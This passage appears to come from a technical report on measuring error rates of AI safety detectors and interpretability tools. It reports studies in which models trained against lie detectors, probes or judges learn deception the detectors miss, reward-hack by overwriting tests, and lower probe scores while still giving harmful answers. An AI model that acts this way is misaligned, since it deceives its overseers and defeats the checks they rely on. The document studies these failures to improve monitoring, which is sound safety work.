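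Training runs have limited budgets, so speed matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems and randomly reversed the test results. Each time a prompt came up, they decided at random, with a given probability, whether to reverse the results for all of its responses together.

| Chance of reversal | r − f | Loss in final score |
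|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 0.9 to 0.6 | under 1 percentage point |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2 points |
| 40% | 0.2 | substantial |

The losses are uncertain. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 10%, reversing the results of each response separately seemed to do more harm than reversing those of a whole group, probably because it distorts the comparison between responses to the same prompt. However, Plesner and colleagues ran the version with separate reversals only twice.

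In these experiments, the underlying reward favoured correct code. A detector usually has a harder job, because developers add it when the other rewards favour something bad. If a bad response earns g points more than a good one before the penalty, the penalty has to make up the difference, which requires

r > f + g / c.

With g = 1, c = 3 and f = 5%, recall has to exceed 38%, so a detector that misses three in five bad responses would be good enough, provided its misses are random.

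### Systematic errors change what the model learns

Now suppose the model can deceive in two ways, one easy to detect and one hard. A good response earns 1 point, a deceptive one earns 2, and a flag costs 3. The detector flags 5% of good responses, 95% of the easy kind and 10% of the hard kind. The average rewards are:

- good response: 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85
- deception that is easy to detect: 2 − 0.95 × 3 = −0.85
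- deception that is hard to detect: 2 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.70

At the start, 9.5% of responses are deceptive in the easy way and 0.5% in the hard way, so the detector's overall recall is 91%, far above the required 38%. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each behaviour by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Good | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Recall |
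|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 19% |
| 5 | 72% | almost none | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.5% | almost none | 96.5% | 10% |

Deception falls from 10% to about 3% in the first two rounds. But the detector's recall has already collapsed by then, and by round 10 almost every response is deceptive. If the detector had missed 9% of each kind at random, deception would have fallen to 0.5% after two rounds and kept falling.

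Recall therefore has to exceed f + g / c for every kind of bad response the model can produce, so average recall is a poor guide. A larger penalty could in principle compensate for low recall, but here it would have to exceed 20 points, and false alarms would then deduct more from the average good response than the one point it earns. If recall on some kind of bad response is no higher than the FPR, no penalty is large enough.

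### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, 2025) tested what happens when a lie detector helps label training data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's AI assistant about rumoured problems, and the assistant either admits or denies that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

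The detector was a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the data. The simulated human labellers preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector exposed it. They valued an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. With these values, they chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time.

They then trained models on the labels with two algorithms. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. DPO trains the model directly on the labelled pairs, without scoring its own answers. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

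| Algorithm | Detector's recall during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied 22% of the time, so two of these models became more honest and one became far less honest. With GRPO, lying rose abruptly when recall fell below about 70%, and most models below that level lied in the great majority of their answers. With DPO, lying increased gradually as recall fell and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

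The formula for random errors doesn't predict this switch. An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, and detection subtracts 3 points, so honesty should earn more on average whenever recall exceeds 1/3. False alarms don't enter the calculation, because a person reviews every flag and corrects the mistaken ones. GRPO needed about twice this recall, which suggests that the misses were systematic and that the models learned to exploit them. The detector used in training missed nearly all of the deceptive models' lies.

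GRPO penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, which is known as KL regularisation, and the strength of this penalty also mattered. At a recall of about 70%, models with a weak penalty told undetected lies in about 90% of their answers, while a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero. At a recall of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

In another version, nobody reviewed the flags, so a truthful answer that triggered the detector also scored −1. With 60,000 pairs, a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%, this avoids 48,600 reviews. The results were similar up to a recall of about 90%, but above that lying seemed to increase again. The detector could reach a recall of 99% only with an FPR above 10%, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that the extra false alarms gave the reward model more information about what triggers the detector. They call these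 results preliminary.

The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters that already had some training in honesty, so the 70% threshold may not carry over to other models. Using a more accurate reward model raised the threshold, which suggests that stronger training systems may need better detectors.

### Accuracy before and during training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests to get full marks without solving anything, which is a form of reward hacking. They penalised responses flagged by a probe, by a language model acting as judge, or by artificial monitors that had the correct labels but randomly flipped some of them.

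A hack earned 3.5 points, while an honest attempt earned about 1.55 on average because only about 35% were correct. If each flag subtracts 3 points and the monitor's errors are random, honest attempts earn more than hacks on average only when the fraction of hacks flagged (r) exceeds the fraction of honest attempts flagged (f) by more than 0.65. If both error rates are equal, this requires an accuracy of about 83%. At 90% accuracy, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

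In the experiment, artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Most runs with the real monitors still ended in reward hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that how well a monitor withstands training may matter more than its initial accuracy.

Recall fell sharply in a second task, where the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. The probe caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

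A stronger penalty suppressed hacking more often, but it also shifted the model's activations further in ways that lowered the probe's scores. At the highest penalty, the model degenerated into giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs. Filtering out flagged responses instead of penalising them avoided the shift in activations, though models still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

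Wong and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for high recall, even if that produces more false alarms. That makes sense when a false alarm only reduces the reward for a good response. But the cheaper version of the lie-detector experiment suggests a limit, because very high recall came with enough false alarms to undermine the training.

### Detectors that change with the model

A detector can also stay useful if developers update it as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this by adjusting models' weights to lower the scores of probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The researchers kept some probes fixed and refitted others after every change to the model by running the same labelled examples through it.

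Models trained against fixed probes for harmfulness learned to satisfy the probes almost perfectly but still gave harmful answers. Training with updated probes made harmful answers much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty, updated probes raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of lying under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, with no loss of general ability.

The harmfulness result is less impressive than it sounds because the models rarely refused harmful requests. They often reinterpreted them, for example by answering a request about bombs with a recipe, and many of their responses were disrupted text. The probes only identified what to avoid, so their scores didn't favour a clear refusal. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and its answers stayed coherent.

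Another way to protect a detector is to run it on a copy of the model that training doesn't change. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce hallucinations (false factual claims) in Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to defend, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes rewarded good retractions and corrections. During training, the reward probes read the original model's activations on the new text, so the trained model could affect the reward only by writing different text.

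The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The contributions were:

- 10 percentage points from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place
- 35 points from placing corrections in the text, which made the model more careful as it continued
- 13 points from the corrections themselves

Only the first item is an improvement in the model's unaided behaviour, so the improvement from training alone is smaller than 58%. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't improve by saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

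When the probes for false claims flagged something, they were right 85% of the time, but they caught only 56% of hallucinations. That recall was enough for a large improvement because a missed claim stayed uncorrected. The reward depended on the other probes, which graded the corrections. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might still lead the model to evade those probes. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the probes' training data and to measure the final result, so its mistakes could affect both.

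### Should interpretability tools stay out of training?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes his argument before offering a conditional defence of the practice.

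The main harm would be to audits. If the chance of a hidden problem is 10%, an audit that finds nothing lowers it to 1.1% when the audit's recall is 90%, but only to 7.2% when training has reduced recall to 30%. An auditor who doesn't know that recall has dropped will be far too confident that there is no problem.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the study of reward hacking, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that it would be a mistake not to investigate the approach. He doesn't know whether using it on the most advanced models would be beneficial overall, but thinks it could be very helpful for safety. He sees little immediate risk, because the approach is hard to fit into the systems developers use to train those models.

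Some evidence suggests that the damage to detectors can be repaired. After training with updated probes, new probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes recovered their accuracy. However, retraining a probe requires examples with trusted labels. Researchers had these for toxicity and instructed lies, but an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal does not have them.

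A probe can lose accuracy even when it is kept out of training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites results from Taufeeque and colleagues in which ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe involved, left deception probes with an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar kinds of text. That is worse than guessing, although results varied widely between the four models. Developers therefore need to measure a probe's errors again after training, whether or not the probe was used in it.

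A compromise is to train with some detectors and reserve others for checking. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, along with a recall above 90%, strong regularisation and algorithms such as DPO that let the model explore less. But a reserved detector may share the weaknesses of the one used in training. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34%.

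*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes keeping a copy of the model from before such training and evaluating that copy as another safeguard. The copy could reveal problems that the training has since hidden, but not ones that arose later. To find those, developers need to have people label a random sample of responses during training, and to stop training if recall on any kind of bad response falls below f + g / c.

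## How much testing shows that a tool meets its tolerance?

A tool meets its tolerance if its true error rate is below the limit, but a test only estimates that rate. It takes about 300 harmless cases without a false alarm to show that a false positive rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. The test cases also need correct labels, which take a lot of work to collect for rare behaviour and often don't exist for a model's beliefs.

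### Two flags in 50 transcripts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated their noise floor for evaluation awareness from only 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. Their NLA measure flagged 2 of them, or 4%, but another 50 could easily have produced zero flags or four.

A 95% confidence interval shows how far off such an estimate could be. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, includes every rate p that satisfies

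|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. For 2 flags in 50, the interval runs from about 1% to 13%. At a true rate of 13%, a sample of 50 would produce two flags or fewer only about 3% of the time.

An evaluation is therefore not clearly above the noise floor if the measure flags 6% of its transcripts. SWE-bench Verified, at 26%, is clearly above it. Even if that figure also came from only 50 transcripts, its interval would start at 16%.

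Testing more transcripts narrows the interval, but slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of n.

| Flags | Transcripts | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 20 | 500 | 4% | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 4% | 3.5% to 4.6% |

These intervals assume that cases are independent. The 50 transcripts yielded 2,500 descriptions, but errors within a transcript often share a cause, so it is safer to count each transcript as one case.

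### The rule of three

For a strict tolerance, the best possible test result is no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. If the test does produce errors, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two.

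| FPR to rule out | Negatives needed with no false alarms | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A tool is likely to pass only if its true error rate is well below its tolerance. A tool with a true FPR of 0.005%, half the limit in the last row, has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 negatives without a false alarm. At 0.001%, the chance is 74%.

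The developer also has to set the threshold before the test. Any tool can avoid false alarms on all 30,000 transcripts if the developer keeps raising the threshold until none remain.

Correct flags also have to be kept out of the false-alarm count. If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, 30,000 transcripts of ordinary traffic contain about three deceptive ones, and a good tool will flag them. Someone therefore has to read every flagged transcript to see whether the flag was right. Unflagged transcripts don't need labels for this purpose, because they can't be false alarms.

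### Why recall is harder to establish

Positive cases are usually few, and each one needs a label. Leong, for example, tested whether a second language model could catch attacks designed to get past a safety classifier. The best-value model, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 41 of 49 attack prompts and 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. The confidence interval runs from 71% to 91% for its recall and from 0.3% to 1.4% for its false positive rate.

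The rule of three also applies to misses. At its loosest threshold, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught all 37 deceptive trajectories in the test, but it could still miss up to about 8% of such cases. To show that its recall is above 90%, a tool has to catch all of about 30 positives. If one transcript in 10,000 is positive, someone would have to read about 300,000 random transcripts to find 30.

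Researchers therefore usually write or provoke the positives themselves. A narrow interval is then easy to get, but it accounts only for sampling error among cases of that kind. For example, the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on lies learned in training than on instructed ones, which testing on another thousand instructed lies would not have revealed.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

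Many published error rates rely on a language model to mark each output as right or wrong. If that model makes mistakes, the measured rate is biased, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose a judge marks 400 of an NLA's 1,000 claims as false. To check the judge, people label a separate sample of 100 false claims and 100 true ones. The judge marks 90 of the false claims as false, but also 20 of the true ones, so it has a recall r of 90% and an FPR f of 20%. The formula that estimates a base rate from the share of transcripts flagged also works here. If q is the share of claims that the judge marks as false, the true share θ is

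θ = (q − f) / (r − f) = (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 29%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows when they overstate or understate a rate. The judge in the example overstates error rates below 67% and understates those above. It would mark about 20% of an NLA's claims as false even if all of them were true, so uncorrected results could never show that the NLA meets a tolerance of 10%.

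The correction also widens the interval, because the judge's error rates are estimates. In the example, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of 18% to 37%. Having the judge mark a million claims instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only from 19 percentage points to 17, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels each for true and false claims, then using the results to decide which kind to collect more of. In the example, that would be labels for true claims, because the judge's FPR contributes most of the uncertainty.

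Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the correction often gives negative estimates when errors are rare. If the judge in the example had marked only 15% of claims as false, the corrected rate would be −7%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to find similar items in different reviews of the same scientific paper. The classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 test pairs that were not similar, a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.2%. The study sets the corrected share to zero whenever the classifier matches less than 3.2% of pairs. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with an FPR from 1% to 9%. If the classifier matched 5% of pairs, the corrected share would be 4.6% at the low end of that range and zero at the high end. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty by randomly redrawing both the classifier's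 error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times.

A judge's error rates can also depend on what it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions from two other models. The difference r − f was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. A difference of 0 would mean that the judge's marks carried no information. The formula divides by this difference, so when it is small, a small error in f becomes a large error in the result. In one subject, correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Anyone who uses a judge to compare two NLAs should therefore check the judge against human labels for each one.

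### An audit of SAEBench

Benchmark scores need the same scrutiny as error rates. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures of overall quality in SAEBench, which Chanin helped to create. The first test scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores is noise. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

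| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probes limited to five latents, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 |

The last two measures did worst in the audit overall. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to one probe, such as a probe for one profession, and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other professions.

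For the second test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, then compared each benchmark score with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Ordinary probing scores tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 in most versions of the test. At the standard setting of 10 latents, TPP had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but with 500 latents removed the correlation was −0.64, meaning that better SAEs tended to score lower. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

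Chanin also scored SAEs at intervals during training. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

The other measures are better, but they still often fail to separate similar SAEs. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE rebuilds activations. The audit did not cover SAEBench's absorption score.

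The synthetic test could not include description scores, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. Chanin checked these scores separately by shuffling the directions of a real SAE's latents, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the rebuilt activation. The description score stayed at 0.790. An SAE with random weights still scored 0.694. A description score therefore measures only whether someone can predict when a latent fires, and it can be fairly high without any learned features.

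### Stable averages, unstable latents

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that average description scores hide instability in the scores of individual latents. The researchers scored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent keeps its score from run to run, and a value near or below 0 means a latent's score in one run doesn't predict its score in the next. The table gives the results for Apertus-8B.

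| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Body of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random choice of excerpts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Choosing a different random set of excerpts largely changed the ranking of the latents, though it should make little difference. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents on one set overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would, which with 250 latents is less than one latent in common on average. The average scores did not show this change. Across four bodies of text, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688.

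Some of the variation between bodies of text may be real, since a latent for legal language has little to respond to in computer code. Differences between texts can't explain the effect of redrawing excerpts from the same text. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the exact values may differ in other pipelines.

These results are compatible with the low noise in Chanin's audit. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents five times, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the noise were independent across latents, individual scores could vary by about 0.06 between runs and the average would still be that steady. The average may be good enough for comparing two SAEs, but an auditor who wants to rely on one latent needs to score it on several draws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the evaluation this way and treating the scores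 with caution if the value in the table is below 0.5 or the lists of best latents overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance.

### What an error report needs

Showing whether a tool meets a tolerance takes more than one percentage. The table shows a report for a hypothetical deception probe.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Transcript |
| Aggregation rule | Highest average score over any 10 tokens |
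| Threshold | 0.93, fixed before the test |
| Labels | Two people read every positive and every flagged transcript |
| Recall | 45 of 50, or 90% (79% to 96%) |
| FPR | 3 of 30,000, or 0.01% (0.003% to 0.03%) |
| Base rate | Assumed to be 1 in 10,000 in use |
| Recall by subgroup | Instructed lies 30 of 30; trained lies 15 of 20 (53% to 89%) |
| FPR by subgroup | Fiction about liars 2 of 1,000 (0.05% to 0.7%) |

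The probe's precision in use, calculated from these entries, is about 47%. It falls to 21% if recall and FPR are both at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, and rises to 74% if both are at the favourable ends, so even 30,000 negatives leave a wide range. The entries also show that the probe is much less reliable on trained lies, and that fiction accounts for two of the three false alarms. Without the unit and the aggregation rule, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.01% meant one false alarm in 10,000 transcripts or in 10,000 tokens.

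For feature descriptions, the report should also state the body of text used, the number of excerpts and how the researchers chose them, the number of random draws, and the model that wrote the descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* lists all of these in its checklist, as well as at least one measure of stability.

### When there is no ground truth

Testing can't show that a tool meets its tolerance if nobody can check the tool's claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they can't calculate recall or a false positive rate for that belief. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable because it may notice clues it had missed while responding, or lie.

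One partial substitute is to change the input or the activations in a way that should change the belief. Suppose a tool has the same recall r and FPR f before and after the change. If the true share of aware transcripts goes from b₁ to b₂, the flagged share changes by

q₂ − q₁ = (r − f) × (b₂ − b₁).

Since r − f can't exceed 1, the true change is at least as large as the measured one. If a more realistic prompt lowered the flagged share from 26% to 16%, we could conclude, without knowing r or f, that awareness fell by at least 10 percentage points.

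However, this assumption may not hold, because a realistic prompt can also reduce the tool's false alarms, for example when the rewriting removes an exam format. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations may introduce the idea of a test without making the model believe it is being tested, and an NLA could then report the idea anyway.

A description is more convincing if editing it also changes the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and turned the edit into a change to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change of the same kind had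 less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the test covers only one prompt and doesn't provide an error rate.

Researchers can test a tool on models with planted objectives, because they know what they trained those models to do. But the sample size is the number of different objectives, and repeating the audit doesn't increase it. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours. Even if a tool detected all 14, its recall could still be as low as 81% under the exact version of the rule of three. That bound would apply to real hidden objectives only if they resembled the planted ones.
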